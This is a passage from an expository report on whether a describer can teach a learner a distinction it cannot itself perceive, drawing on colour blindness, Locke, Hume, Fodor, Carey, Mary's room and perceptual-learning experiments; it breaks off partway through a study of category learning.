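# Can a describer teach a learner concepts it cannot itself perceive?

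## The question and its terms

A concept is a building block of thought. Someone who has the concept of a cat can think about cats, tell them from other animals and draw conclusions about a cat they haven't seen before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out philosophers' three main views of what a concept is: a mental representation (something like a word in an inner language), an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The ability view is the most useful for studying how a concept passes from one party to another, because an experimenter can test an ability.

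People acquire many of their concepts with help. A describer supplies words, labels or feedback, and a learner combines these with what it perceives. Either may be a person or a model; the describer may also be an instrument, and the learner an animal. Usually the describer can perceive the distinction being taught, as when a parent points at a cat and names it. The harder question is whether the learner can acquire a distinction that the describer cannot perceive, or perceives but cannot put into words. Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have worked on versions of this question, mostly without much reference to one another.

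### The colour-blind teacher

Suppose a teacher with red-green colour blindness is teaching a learner with ordinary colour vision. They have a heap of tokens, alike in size, shape and material, half of them red and half green. Each token has a tag that only the teacher can see. The red tokens' tags have one code and the green tokens' tags have another. The teacher picks up a token, reads its tag and says "A" or "B". The learner sees the token's colour and hears the label. The teacher need not know that the tags have anything to do with colour. The target concept is what the learner is supposed to acquire, in this case the difference between red and green tokens.

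Red-green colour blindness, the teacher's condition, affects about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European origin, according to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* (Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues, 2021). It arises in the cone cells, the eye's receptors for colour. The cones for long or medium wavelengths are missing in some people and malfunction in others, so the severity varies a good deal. The teacher in the example has the severe form.

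Even a severely colour-blind teacher might tell the tokens apart by brightness if the red ones happened to look darker. *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming* treats this as a key issue for colour tests, and adds that people with different cones also differ in which lights look equally bright to them. Tokens that match in brightness for the teacher may therefore not quite match for the learner. The easiest remedy is for the maker to vary the brightness widely within both colours, so that nobody can use it to tell them apart. According to *Little information loss with red-green color deficient vision in natural environments*, colour-blind people lose little information in natural scenes, by contrast, partly because lightness varies so much within them.

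Traffic lights are close to a real version of the example. *Colour vision restrictions for driving* points out that a driver who confuses red and green can go by the standard position of the lamps. The same driver could teach a child at a crossing which light is "red", but the child can see both the position and the colour, and might learn the position instead. This cannot happen with the tokens, because the tag is hidden from the learner.

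### Where the describer falls short

Describers fail to convey a distinction for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

Sometimes the describer lacks the sense or the input altogether. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026), a study of remote help for blind people, follows a blind woman, Laura, and a sighted assistant, Morgan, as they look for a stain on a blanket. Morgan watches through Laura's camera, tells her to move her hand to the right, and then says "right there". Laura scratches the spot, and Morgan confirms it. Morgan can see the stain but can't feel the fabric, so Laura has to find out for herself whether the stain feels stiff or sticky.

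Light from the token reaches the token teacher's eyes, and the teacher sees the token well enough to pick it up, but responds to red and green alike. Colour-blind people have the same difficulty with food. *Development and validation of a questionnaire assessing the quality of life impact* lists 36 everyday problems of colour confusion, including telling whether fruit is ripe and whether food is fully cooked. Someone who cannot see that a tomato has ripened would find it hard to teach a child to see it.

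Other describers can tell things apart well but can't say what cues they use. For example, most people recognise a friend's voice on the telephone within a word or two, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out from a dozen others.

A describer may explain a distinction in terms the learner lacks. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of explaining general relativity to someone with hardly any mathematics or physics. A passenger on a sailing boat who doesn't understand the skipper's instruction to "ease the sheet" has a milder version of the problem. The passenger knows what a rope is and only needs to hear that sailors call this one a sheet. The listener without the mathematics lacks the concepts as well as the words, so a translation would not help.

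These shortfalls are worth separating because they call for different remedies. An instrument can replace a missing sense or a missing discrimination, as the tag does for the token teacher and a thermometer does for a cook who cannot see whether the meat is done. The friend on the telephone does not need an instrument. Someone who can discriminate but not articulate can still point to examples or play recordings. If the learner lacks the terms, the describer has to teach those first. One describer can have several of these problems at once.

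### Descriptions, labels and feedback

The signals a describer can send also differ. A description conveys what a concept's instances are like in terms the describer assumes the learner has, such as "the A tokens are the colour of a ripe tomato." A label gives only the group an example belongs to, as when the describer holds up a token and says "A". Ostension, or teaching by pointing, is similar to labelling, except that the describer chooses which instances to point at and can choose well or badly.

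Labels and pointing both leave open which property matters. Sumers and colleagues, who had people teach one another the value of coloured shapes in a game, note that a learner who watches the teacher collect a pink circle cannot tell whether its colour, its shape, or both mattered. The token learner is in the same position after one verdict. The token that the teacher called "A" was red, but it may also have had a chipped edge, and it came out of the heap before lunch. Further examples can rule out the chip and the time of day if those vary.

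The last signal is right-or-wrong feedback, in which the learner sorts a token and the teacher then accepts or rejects the choice. With only two groups, this gives as much information as a label, since a token that is not an A must be a B, but with more groups it gives less. Suppose there are ten equally likely groups and the learner guesses blindly. A label carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Right-or-wrong feedback carries about 0.47 bits on average, a seventh as much, because a verdict of "wrong" rules out only one group. This amount changes as the learner's guesses improve with practice.

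The token teacher can give labels and feedback using only the tags, but would have to get any description of the tokens' appearance from somebody who can see them.

### What the learner might gain

"Learning the concept" can mean at least four things. A learner may pick up facts about the concept, such as that the A tokens are the ones that resemble tomatoes. It may become able to sort the cases it has already met. It may become able to recognise new cases. It may also come to have an experience, such as that of seeing red.

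Someone can sort known cases without being able to recognise new ones. A learner who ignores colour and memorises twenty tokens by their scratches will sort all twenty correctly but would not know where to put a twenty-first. The teacher, who relies on the tags, sorts every tagged token correctly but does no better than chance when the maker forgets to print a tag. The learner in this example already had the experience of colour before the lesson, so it did not come from the teacher. In other cases, learning may well produce a new experience, as when a wine taster learns to tell apart two wines that once tasted the same. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception that comes with practice.

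Many real people have one of these gains without another. The clearest evidence comes from the reverse of the token arrangement, in which the learner lacks the perception and everyone else has it. Someone blind from birth cannot match a shirt to trousers by looking, but *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange the colours in a circle. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that blind adults' judgements of how similar visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning almost exactly match those of sighted adults.

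Knowing such facts does not guarantee using them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most of the blind participants were highly accurate at naming the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they did not use colour when asked to sort the same kind of produce into groups. The article also cites work by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. So a learner may also miss some of the facts, and seems more likely to miss fine comparisons than coarse ones, though one pair of animals is weak evidence for that.

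Colour-blind people can know that red and green are very different without being able to see that difference. Jonauskaite and colleagues summarise studies in which participants arranged colours by similarity. When the colours were presented as words, colour-blind participants arranged them along three axes: red to green, blue to yellow, and dark to light. When the same people arranged patches of colour, the red-green axis collapsed, leaving the other two.

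Recognition further divides into finding an object and identifying it once found. In *Visual Search in the Real World*, people with colour vision deficiencies looked for objects on a lawn while a camera tracked their gaze. They found yellow targets about as well as other people did but were much worse at finding red ones. Once their eyes had landed on a red target, however, they made few mistakes in identifying it. Such a person can therefore mostly recognise a red object already in front of them, but cannot reliably pick one out of the grass at a distance.

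Whether people like this share everyone else's concept of red is an old puzzle. Berson (2013), in *Color Primitive*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's version, in which an entire tribe is colour-blind and lives very well. Wittgenstein asked whether the tribe would have developed all our colour names, and expected that outsiders would have difficulty learning its language. On the ability view of concepts, the puzzle may have no single answer. A colour-blind speaker has some of the abilities that go with "red" and lacks others, and listing which ones is more informative than deciding whether the speaker has the concept.

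### Features, representations and training

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use the word "feature" inconsistently, sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture, and sometimes for the part of a network that responds to it. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "feature" only for a property of the input that a perceiver or model can respond to separately from other properties. A representation is the internal state by which the learner encodes the input.

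In artificial neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple numerical units, a representation is a list of numbers. Many researchers assume that a layer encodes its features as directions in the space of such lists. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts this working assumption, which amounts to roughly the following, for an input x:

r(x) ≈ f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + …

Here r(x) is the representation, each v is the direction for one feature, and each f(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in x. If the network encodes redness, one f(x) is high for red tokens and low for green ones.

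Without the tag, two tokens that differ only in being red or green produce the same representation in the teacher, so r(red) = r(green). Any function g that the teacher applies to that representation gives the same result for both, so g(r(red)) = g(r(green)). The teacher therefore can't recover the difference by further reasoning and needs another input, such as the tag.

A network develops its representations through training; nobody writes them by hand. Supervised training uses a set of labeled examples. The network takes in an example and produces a score for each group, and a formula called the loss measures how far these scores are from the correct label. For each of the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats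 this over many examples. Engineers then test the network on examples they kept out of the training set, so the distinction between known and new cases applies here too.

A network small enough to follow on paper has two inputs, redness (+1 for a red token, −1 for a green one) and brightness, with one weight for each. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability that the token is an A. Both weights start at zero, so every token gets a probability of 0.5. The error is the correct answer (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the probability, and the standard rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input.

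| Token and verdict | Error | Change to redness weight | Change to brightness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, brightness 0.3, "A" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.15 |
| Green, brightness 0.3, "B" | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.15 |
| Both together | | +1.0 | 0 |

After this one step, the network gives the red token a probability of about 0.73 of being an A and the green one about 0.27. The changes to the brightness weight cancelled out because brightness did not correlate with the verdicts. This example is easy because the network receives redness as a number. A network that receives the raw pixels of a photograph has to compute any such quantity in its own layers, and other properties of the picture may also correlate with the verdicts.

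People who oversee AI systems are in the token teacher's position whenever they choose the instructions, labels or feedback for a system that responds to features they cannot perceive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. An overseer therefore has to know which distinctions these signals can convey.

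## What a description can build from concepts the learner already has

A description can give a learner far more information than a label, but only if the learner understands its terms. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke divided ideas into complex ones, which have other ideas as parts, and simple ones, such as the idea of red, which have none. He argued that words can give a learner a new complex idea but not a new simple one.

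Locke's reason is that a definition explains one word by several others that differ in meaning, and several different ideas put together cannot amount to an idea that has no parts. He adds that not every word can have a definition, because the words in each definition would need defining in turn. Simple ideas therefore have to come from the senses. Locke challenges anyone who disagrees to convey the taste of a pineapple in words. He admits that comparing it with tastes the listener knows would bring them closer to the idea, but it would not give them the taste itself. He also describes a studious blind man who, after consulting his books and friends about colours, boasted that he understood scarlet and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

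Words are better at teaching complex ideas than simple ones. A blind person who has felt shapes can learn from words what a statue is. Someone who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow can learn what one is from an account of its size, shape and position and the order of its colours. The same account fails with a listener born blind, who lacks the ideas of the colours. A learner who has an idea but doesn't know the word for it needs only a synonym. For example, a passenger on a sailing boat who has never heard a rope called a sheet can learn the word by being told that it means a rope.

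### Hume's missing shade of blue

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), turned this into a general rule, which philosophers call the copy principle, that every idea either copies an earlier impression (his word for a vivid perception or feeling) or combines and alters such copies. We can think of a golden mountain, for example, by joining our ideas of gold and a mountain. Hume claimed that he could trace any idea, however elaborate, to impressions, and challenged opponents to produce one that he couldn't. He also claimed that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so a blind man has no notion of colours. But many blind people know how colours relate to one another, so this claim is too strong if such knowledge counts as a notion of colours.

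Hume then gave an exception to his own rule. He imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If all the other blues are arranged in front of him from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap, Hume argued, because the two shades on either side of it differ more than other neighbouring shades do. Hume thought the man could also imagine the missing shade, but dismissed the case as too unusual to change the rule.

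The exception is more useful than Hume allowed. Suppose the blues differ only in lightness and are numbered 1 to 9, with 5 missing. The man has seen 4 and 6, and their average is 5. For someone who has seen only greys, averaging doesn't work. If each colour is a pair of numbers, one for lightness and one for blueness, every grey has a blueness of 0, so averaging greys never produces a blue. Hume's man can fill the gap because he already has the dimension on which it lies, so his success would give no reason to think that someone who has seen only greys could do the same.

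Hume ran no experiment and relied on his readers to agree with him. If they are right to agree, a description can teach some simple ideas by giving their position among ideas the learner already has. The describer need not have seen the shade either. A colour-blind clerk in a paint shop could read in the catalogue that number 5 lies halfway between 4 and 6, and tell a customer. Whether this would work for Locke's pineapple depends on whether its taste is a new mixture of sweetness, sourness and known smells or has some quality the learner has never experienced, and neither Locke nor Hume had a way to find out which.

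### Knowing a thing without having met it

Bertrand Russell's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), distinguishes two ways of knowing a thing. We know something by acquaintance when we are directly aware of it, without inferring it from anything else. Someone looking at a table is acquainted with the brown they see, and learning that the brown is rather dark does not make them know the colour itself any better. We know something by description when we know that exactly one thing fits a phrase of the form "the so-and-so". Historians know that the man in the iron mask existed, and know various facts about him, without knowing who he was.

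Russell's descriptions have to single something out, but they need not convey what it is like. The teacher with the tokens can think of red as "the colour that the A tokens share", which picks out the right colour but would not help anyone imagine it.

Russell also held that every proposition we can understand is made up entirely of things we are acquainted with. This keeps Locke's restriction, except that the parts no longer have to be sensory, because Russell thought we are also acquainted with general ideas such as whiteness, diversity and brotherhood. A description built from such parts can take us beyond our own experience. Nobody alive has met Bismarck, but a reader who understands "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" can think about him and learn that he was an astute diplomat.

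### Fodor's argument

Locke, Hume and Russell all took it that a learner needs some concepts before descriptions are any use. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the learner needs nearly all of them. He published the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record how he restated it to a panel of critics. It runs as follows:

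1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and to test that hypothesis against evidence.
2. The learner needs concepts in order to form the hypothesis. If the target concept is primitive, meaning that it has no simpler concepts as parts, only that concept itself will do.
3. Most of the concepts that people express in single words are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts. The token learner hears "A" whenever the teacher holds up a red token. On Fodor's account, the learner forms the hypothesis that a token is an A if and only if it is red. But a learner who can form this hypothesis already has the concept of red, and has learned only which word the teacher uses for it.

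Fodor pointed out that the empiricists had already accepted that primitive concepts are unlearned. Hume would have disputed only how many there are. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014) illustrates how many Fodor's argument implies. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has more than 500,000 words that do not divide into smaller meaningful parts, and on his argument virtually all the concepts they express are innate, a view she calls "Mad Dog Nativism". She accepts his premise that most such concepts have no definition in simpler terms, but argues against the other two.

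By 2005 Fodor preferred a version of his argument that does not depend on how many concepts are primitive. Suppose that "bachelor" means "unmarried man". To learn the concept, someone must test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men, which requires thinking about being an unmarried man. Fodor said that anyone who can think about that already has the concept, so nobody learns even a concept that has a definition.

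This version assumes that having a concept means being able to think about the property. Fodor rejected the view that having a concept is an ability, such as being able to sort things. He thought we sort things by thinking about them, so sorting is only a sign that we have the concept. He also allowed that unlearned concepts need not be innate. Experience might trigger them, as seeing a moving object soon after hatching makes a duckling follow it.

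*Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) keeps hypothesis testing as an account of learning but rejects Fodor's assumption that anyone who thinks a thought must already have been able to think it. People sometimes do by luck what they have no ability to do, as when a beginner hits the bullseye. Many cognitive scientists believe that the mind generates hypotheses partly at random, so a learner could stumble on a new combination of concepts, test it, and only afterwards be able to think it at will. A description could presumably bring the parts together too, and more quickly than luck. Someone who has never put "unmarried" and "man" together will do so on hearing the definition of "bachelor".

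### Learning without hypotheses

Carey's case against the first premise starts with animals such as the indigo bunting, a songbird that migrates by the stars. The pole star changes over thousands of years, so evolution could not simply have built in a picture of it. Steven Emlen found that nestlings watch which part of the night sky the rest turns around and store the pattern of stars there. In a planetarium, he made the sky turn around a point he chose, and the birds treated that point as north when the time came to migrate. Carey argues that a bird computes a single answer from what it sees, rather than weighing one candidate for north against another.

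She concedes that a bunting's representation of north is closer to perception than to thought. For people, she describes a similar mechanism that yields real concepts. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time forms a concept that amounts to "the same kind of animal as that one". They remember what the animal looked like but treat every detail as open to correction, since this one may have been unusual. The concept has no definition, and they could not have had thoughts about kangaroos before seeing one.

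Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis explain how such a concept can be about kangaroos. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, they complain that most earlier replies to Fodor left out how anyone acquires a new primitive concept. Their answer, which Laurence presented to the 2005 panel, borrows Fodor's theory of meaning. Roughly, a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs reliably cause the thinker to use it. Something in the thinker has to maintain that connection, and Laurence and Margolis call it a sustaining mechanism. For dogs, it consists of a record of how dogs usually look and behave, and a disposition to count as dogs only things that share the deeper nature of the typical cases. Because of that disposition, a cat that looks like a dog on a dark night doesn't count as one.

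The learner's record of the signs that something is a dog comes from experience, but it is not a definition of *dog*. Two people could rely on quite different signs, and both their symbols would still mean *dog* because dogs reliably cause both. The concept is therefore still primitive, even though the learner acquired it by gathering relevant information.

Fodor, who was on the panel, replied that acquiring a concept does not mean learning it. Suppose studying hydrodynamics made the concept of a dog pop into people's heads. They would have learned something, but nobody would say they had learned the concept of a dog. He said that many Greeks thought stars were holes in the curtain of heaven, and that even a theory this wrong could connect a thinker to the stars. For Fodor, learning requires that the experience be evidence for what the person learns, and he doubted that anyone could explain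 how sustaining mechanisms meet this requirement. He predicted that a theory rich enough to connect somebody to gold would already use the concept of gold.

Laurence answered that information about how dogs look is relevant to dogs in a way that hydrodynamics is not. He finally offered to give up the word "learning" if Fodor agreed that the concept was neither innate nor the result of something like a kick in the head. By then they disagreed mostly about what counts as learning, which a describer doesn't need to settle. Laurence and Margolis's model allows a describer to supply part of the record in words. Somebody who has heard of a large animal that hops on its hind legs and carries its young in a pouch has a good chance of recognising their first kangaroo.

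### Number words before numbers

In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) challenges the premise that new concepts must be combinations of old ones. She describes a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner first acquires a set of words that are related to one another but have little or no other meaning. These words serve as placeholders and acquire their meaning later. Her main example is how children learn to count.

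Before they learn number words, infants can keep track of three or four individual objects. They can also estimate larger quantities, but too roughly to tell ten from eleven. Children's capacity for language adds distinctions such as one versus several, but none of these abilities lets a child think of exactly seven.

American middle-class children can recite the number words and go through the motions of counting soon after their second birthday, but they take another year and a half to two years to understand what counting is for. At first they know what "one" means and treat the other number words as meaning roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", then "three" and "four". Until they understand counting, they cannot produce a set of five on request, or say how many there will be when somebody adds one to a set of five. Carey reports that a child who knows only "one"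 and "two" on one test knows only those two on the others, so a single confusing task is unlikely to explain these failures.

In her account of the next step, the child has learned the list by heart, but at first it means no more than "a, b, c, d". Separately, the child has matched the first few words to remembered sets, so "two" goes with any collection that pairs off one to one with a stored pair. Then the child notices that these words are also the first words in the list, and that moving one word along goes with adding one thing. From those few cases the child concludes that, throughout the list, if a word stands for n, the next word stands for n + 1, which gives "seven" an exact meaning without anyone having defined it.

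Placeholders also help older children, who often have a single notion of heaviness where adults distinguish weight from density. When a teacher tells them that density equals weight divided by volume, they can gather only that something equals something else divided by a third thing. Carey describes a curriculum by her colleague Smith that gives the formula meaning. Many pupils say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, and the teacher has them reconcile this with the measurable weight of fifty grains. They also work with drawings of dots in boxes, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the dots per box for density.

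This modifies Locke's condition that the learner must already have every part. A description in terms the learner lacks may still give them a structure, but the content has to come from elsewhere. The formula would have been useless without the rice and the boxes. Similarly, children can get the list of numbers from a toy that sings up to ten, but they also need to hear "two" and "three" applied to actual things, which the toy can't do.

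### Rey's reply

In *Innate and Learned*, Georges Rey (2014) objects that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power that Carey wants it to explain. A child who concludes that each word stands for one more than the last must already be able to think "one more than the last". The evidence from the first four words also fits endless other rules, such as one where each word adds one as far as "seven" and then the numbers start again from one. Rey connects this with a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the emeralds alone cannot explain why we expect the next one to be green.

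As Carey reports Rey's distinction, a person manifests a concept when they can use it now, and possesses it if they have the potential to do so. On Rey's view, bootstrapping may help children to manifest *seven*, but they possessed it all along. Carey answers that possession in this sense is empty, because nobody denies that children have the potential to end up with the concept. On Goodman's puzzle, she regards the constraints that steer children towards one rule as a matter for experiments, and does not think she has to justify induction. She concedes that nobody yet knows what logic children are born with, and that if it turned out to be enough to express arithmetic, she would no longer claim that this episode increases what they can express.

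Dedre Gentner told the 2005 panel about an experiment in which she and Laura Namy showed four-year-olds a picture of a tricycle, called it a "dax", and asked which of two other things was also a dax. The children typically chose a pair of spectacles, which has two round parts like wheels. When another group saw a bicycle and a tricycle and heard that both were daxes, they chose a skateboard. If the children had only been adding up similarities of shape, seeing the bicycle as well should have made them more likely to choose the spectacles. Gentner thinks that the shared word led the children to compare the two, and that comparing them helped the children notice what vehicles have in common. She said this knowledge had not exactly been missing before, only hard for the children to get at, which fits Rey's view at least as well as Carey's.

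However, their views leave enough common ground for a describer who wants to know whether words help. Both can accept that a two-year-old cannot think "exactly seven" and that a child who understands counting can. Rey also allows that some children may gain this ability through bootstrapping.

### Mary and the complete description

Locke's examples don't show whether a longer or cleverer description would have succeeded. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson removed that doubt by stipulating that the learner knows every physical fact about colour vision, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they look at a ripe tomato. The learner, Mary, is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and learned about the world from black-and-white books and television. Her colour vision is normal, but she has never had the chance to use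 it. One day she leaves the room and sees something red.

Jackson thought it obvious that Mary then learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical. He later abandoned this conclusion, but philosophers still argue over what she gains.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities but learns no new fact. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. Someone who has read everything about cycling makes a similar advance when they learn to ride. Earl Conee objected with the example of Martha, who is very good at visualising shades that lie between two she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but could imagine it if she tried. Conee argues that until she tries, she has the ability to imagine cherry red without knowing what it looks like, so the ability can't be the same thing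 as the knowledge. Martha resembles Hume's man with the missing shade, and a description could tell her which two shades cherry red lies between.

Brian Loar and others replied instead that Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about. Inside the room she had a scientific concept of what happens when people see red. Outside it she acquires a phenomenal concept, one that people normally form by having the experience, of the same thing. Similarly, someone might know a lot about Samuel Clemens and then meet him under the name Mark Twain. Critics such as David Chalmers press for a physical explanation of why people have such concepts.

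These replies disagree with Jackson about what the world contains but accept that Mary's books did not give her what seeing the tomato did. Daniel Dennett rejects both claims. In his version of the story, someone tries to trick Mary by showing her a blue banana, and she spots the trick at once because she knows in full detail how her brain would respond to blue and to yellow. If he is right, a description can teach recognition when it completely covers the learner's own reactions. No actual describer can give such a description, so Locke's limit still holds in practice. Mary could also have used an instrument that measures wavelengths to identify red from the start, without knowing what red looks like.

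### What the describer has to know

These arguments all concern what the learner must have, and they require much less of the describer. Suppose a blind man has read that a rainbow is an arc with red on the outside and violet on the inside, and he tells this to a child who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow. The child can recognise the next one that appears, so the blind man has taught the concept without ever having perceived any of its colours.

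Locke might have hesitated over this, because he held that words stand primarily for ideas in the speaker's mind, and a man born blind has no idea of red. But on Locke's own account, the word calls up an idea in the child, whoever is speaking, because common use has connected it with colours the child has seen.

The blind man still has to get the right words, in the right arrangement, from someone else. If he has misremembered the order of the colours, he cannot check by looking at the sky, as the child can. The token teacher could likewise pass on a friend's comparison with ripe tomatoes, and a learner who has seen tomatoes could then sort even untagged tokens.

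Neither describer could do this with a learner who had never seen red. Telling a novice that one wine is more tannic than another also would not help if the two still taste the same to them.

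## How a learner comes to perceive a difference nobody described

William James, the nineteenth-century American psychologist, mentioned people who know a particular wine so well that they can taste whether a glass came from the upper or the lower half of the bottle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* (2017) gives this as a standard example of perceptual learning. To count as perceptual learning, a change in perception has to last and to come from practice or experience. After someone stares at a waterfall, the rocks beside it appear to move, but this doesn't count because the effect lasts only perhaps half a minute. A cataract operation changes a patient's vision permanently, but it doesn't count either because the change comes from surgery.

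Perceptual learning also differs from a change of belief. A concertgoer who reads in the programme that a movement is a scherzo gains a new belief, but the music may sound the same as before. Beliefs can also change faster than perception. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people practised looking for certain letters, and the experimenters then turned those letters into distractors. The participants tried to ignore the letters, but their attention still went to them automatically.

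### How perception changes

*Perceptual Learning* (Jenkin, 2023) draws on a classification by the psychologist Robert Goldstone that includes differentiation, in which a learner comes to perceive a difference they previously missed. For example, many Japanese speakers have trouble hearing the difference between the English sounds /r/ and /l/. Experimenters trained six Japanese speakers who had lived in the United States for six months to three years, and the trainees got better at telling the two sounds apart.

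Unitization does the opposite, combining several things into one. A practised reader, for example, sees a written word as a single thing rather than a row of letters. In *Unitization during category learning*, Goldstone (2000) had some people sort objects by a single part, while others had to consider five parts together. The five-part task became much easier with practice and the one-part task did not, which suggests that people had begun to see the five parts as a unit.

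In attentional weighting, practice changes how much attention a learner gives each part of a scene. Expert fencers look more at an opponent's upper trunk, while less experienced fencers look more at the upper leg. A coach could presumably tell a beginner to watch the trunk, but it is much less clear what a teacher could tell someone who hears /r/ and /l/ as the same sound.

Learners who have no language, and so cannot be helped by descriptions, also improve with practice. Jenkin cites experiments in which guppies learned to tell colours and shapes apart and babies of three and a half months learned to tell faces apart by the spacing of their features.

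### Squares that differ in brightness or saturation

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, tested whether labels alone can change what people perceive. One of his four experiments used coloured squares that varied in brightness and in saturation, which is how vivid a colour is. An experimenter can adjust the two separately, but people normally perceive them together and cannot attend to one while ignoring the other. Psychologists call such dimensions integral. They call size and brightness separable, because people can see that a square has grown without confusing this with a change in brightness.

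*REFRESH*, a paper on how people judge similarity, describes the design, in which people in training saw each of sixteen squares twenty times. One group learned one label for the eight less saturated squares and another for the eight more saturated ones. A second group learned labels that divided the squares by brightness, and a third learned four labels, one for each combination of high or low brightness and saturation. All three groups also judged whether two squares were the same or different, and the different pairs were neighbours in the set. A comparison group took this test without any training.

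Goldstone measured sensitivity, which psychologists write as d′. In its simplest form,

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here "hits" is the proportion of different pairs that a person calls different, "false alarms" is the proportion of identical pairs they call different, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who says "different" to 84% of the different pairs and 16% of the identical ones has a d′ of about 2. If they say it equally often to both kinds of pair, their d′ is zero, however often that is. So a person's d′ doesn't rise just because they become readier to say "different".

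Training made people better at telling apart squares with different labels. The improvement was smaller when the squares varied in brightness and saturation, which are integral dimensions, than when they varied in brightness and size, which are separable. In one case, with separable dimensions, Goldstone also found that people became worse at telling apart squares that shared a label, but later experiments with more complex objects mostly found no such loss. A describer who gives things the same label may therefore occasionally make a learner worse at telling them apart, but the evidence that different labels make a learner better at it is much stronger.

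A small calculation shows how labels could pull apart two dimensions that the learner perceives only in combination. Suppose that brightness (b) and saturation (s) each take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, which gives sixteen squares, and that the label is "A" whenever b is above zero. The learner's visual system supplies only two mixtures:

m₁ = b + s  and  m₂ = b − s

A learner who sorts by m₁ alone, guessing when it is zero, gets twelve of the sixteen squares right on average. Adding the two mixtures cancels out saturation and leaves 2b, which is enough to sort all sixteen correctly. Right-or-wrong feedback can therefore move a learner from the first method towards the second without anyone mentioning brightness. This is only an illustration, and the brain may do it differently, but it shows that the learner needs input that preserves the difference in some form. The colour-blind teacher represents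 a red token and a green one identically, so no amount of feedback would enable that teacher to see the difference.

### Faces with no obvious dimensions

Goldstone and Steyvers (2001), in *The sensitization and differentiation of dimensions during category learning*, created dimensions that, unlike brightness and saturation, had no names. They blended photographs of two bald men in different proportions to produce a series of faces that ran from one man to the other. They did the same with a second pair, then mixed the two series together to make a grid. A line through the middle of the grid divided the faces into two groups, and participants learned from feedback which group each face belonged to.

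They then had to learn a new dividing line. For some people it was at 90 degrees to the old one and followed the other series of blends, while for others it was at 45 degrees and cut across both series. If the faces are spread evenly around the centre of the grid, the 45-degree line leaves three-quarters of them in their old groups, and the 90-degree line leaves only half. People who had only memorised each face's group should therefore have found the 45-degree line easier. But the people given the 90-degree line did better, which suggests that the first task had taught them to see the faces in terms of two dimensions that Goldstone and Steyvers had invented.

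*Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, which describes this test, cautions that nobody checked after the training whether people could judge one dimension while ignoring changes in the other. The experiment does show that the two dimensions had acquired a special status for the participants, but the dimensions may not have become as separate as size and brightness.

The participants could not say much about what they had learned. Some said that the A faces looked happier, but they could presumably tell happy faces from unhappy ones before the experiment, and this had not been enough to sort the blends. People who had learned quite different groupings also sometimes described them in similar words. A new learner given only these descriptions would not have sorted the blends well.

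### Learning by looking

A learner may not need anyone to supply a label. In *Mere Exposure Alters Category Learning of Novel Objects*, Folstein, Gauthier and Palmeri (2010) showed people cartoon humanoids whose heads, wings, bodies and arms varied. In one group, each kind of head always came with the same kind of body, and each kind of wing with the same kind of arm. In a second group, heads went with wings and bodies with arms. A third group saw random combinations, and a fourth saw cartoon fish. Each of the 128 participants watched 480 pictures and pressed the space bar when one was off-centre, a task unrelated to the parts.

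All of them then learned, with feedback, to sort the same sixteen new humanoids into "Mogs" and "Nibs". No single part was enough to tell the two apart. For example, a humanoid might be a Mog if it had a furry head and a square body or a bald head and a round body, and a Nib if it had either of the other two combinations. A similar rule worked for wings and arms. The first group had already seen the useful parts vary together, while the second had seen the wrong parts vary together.

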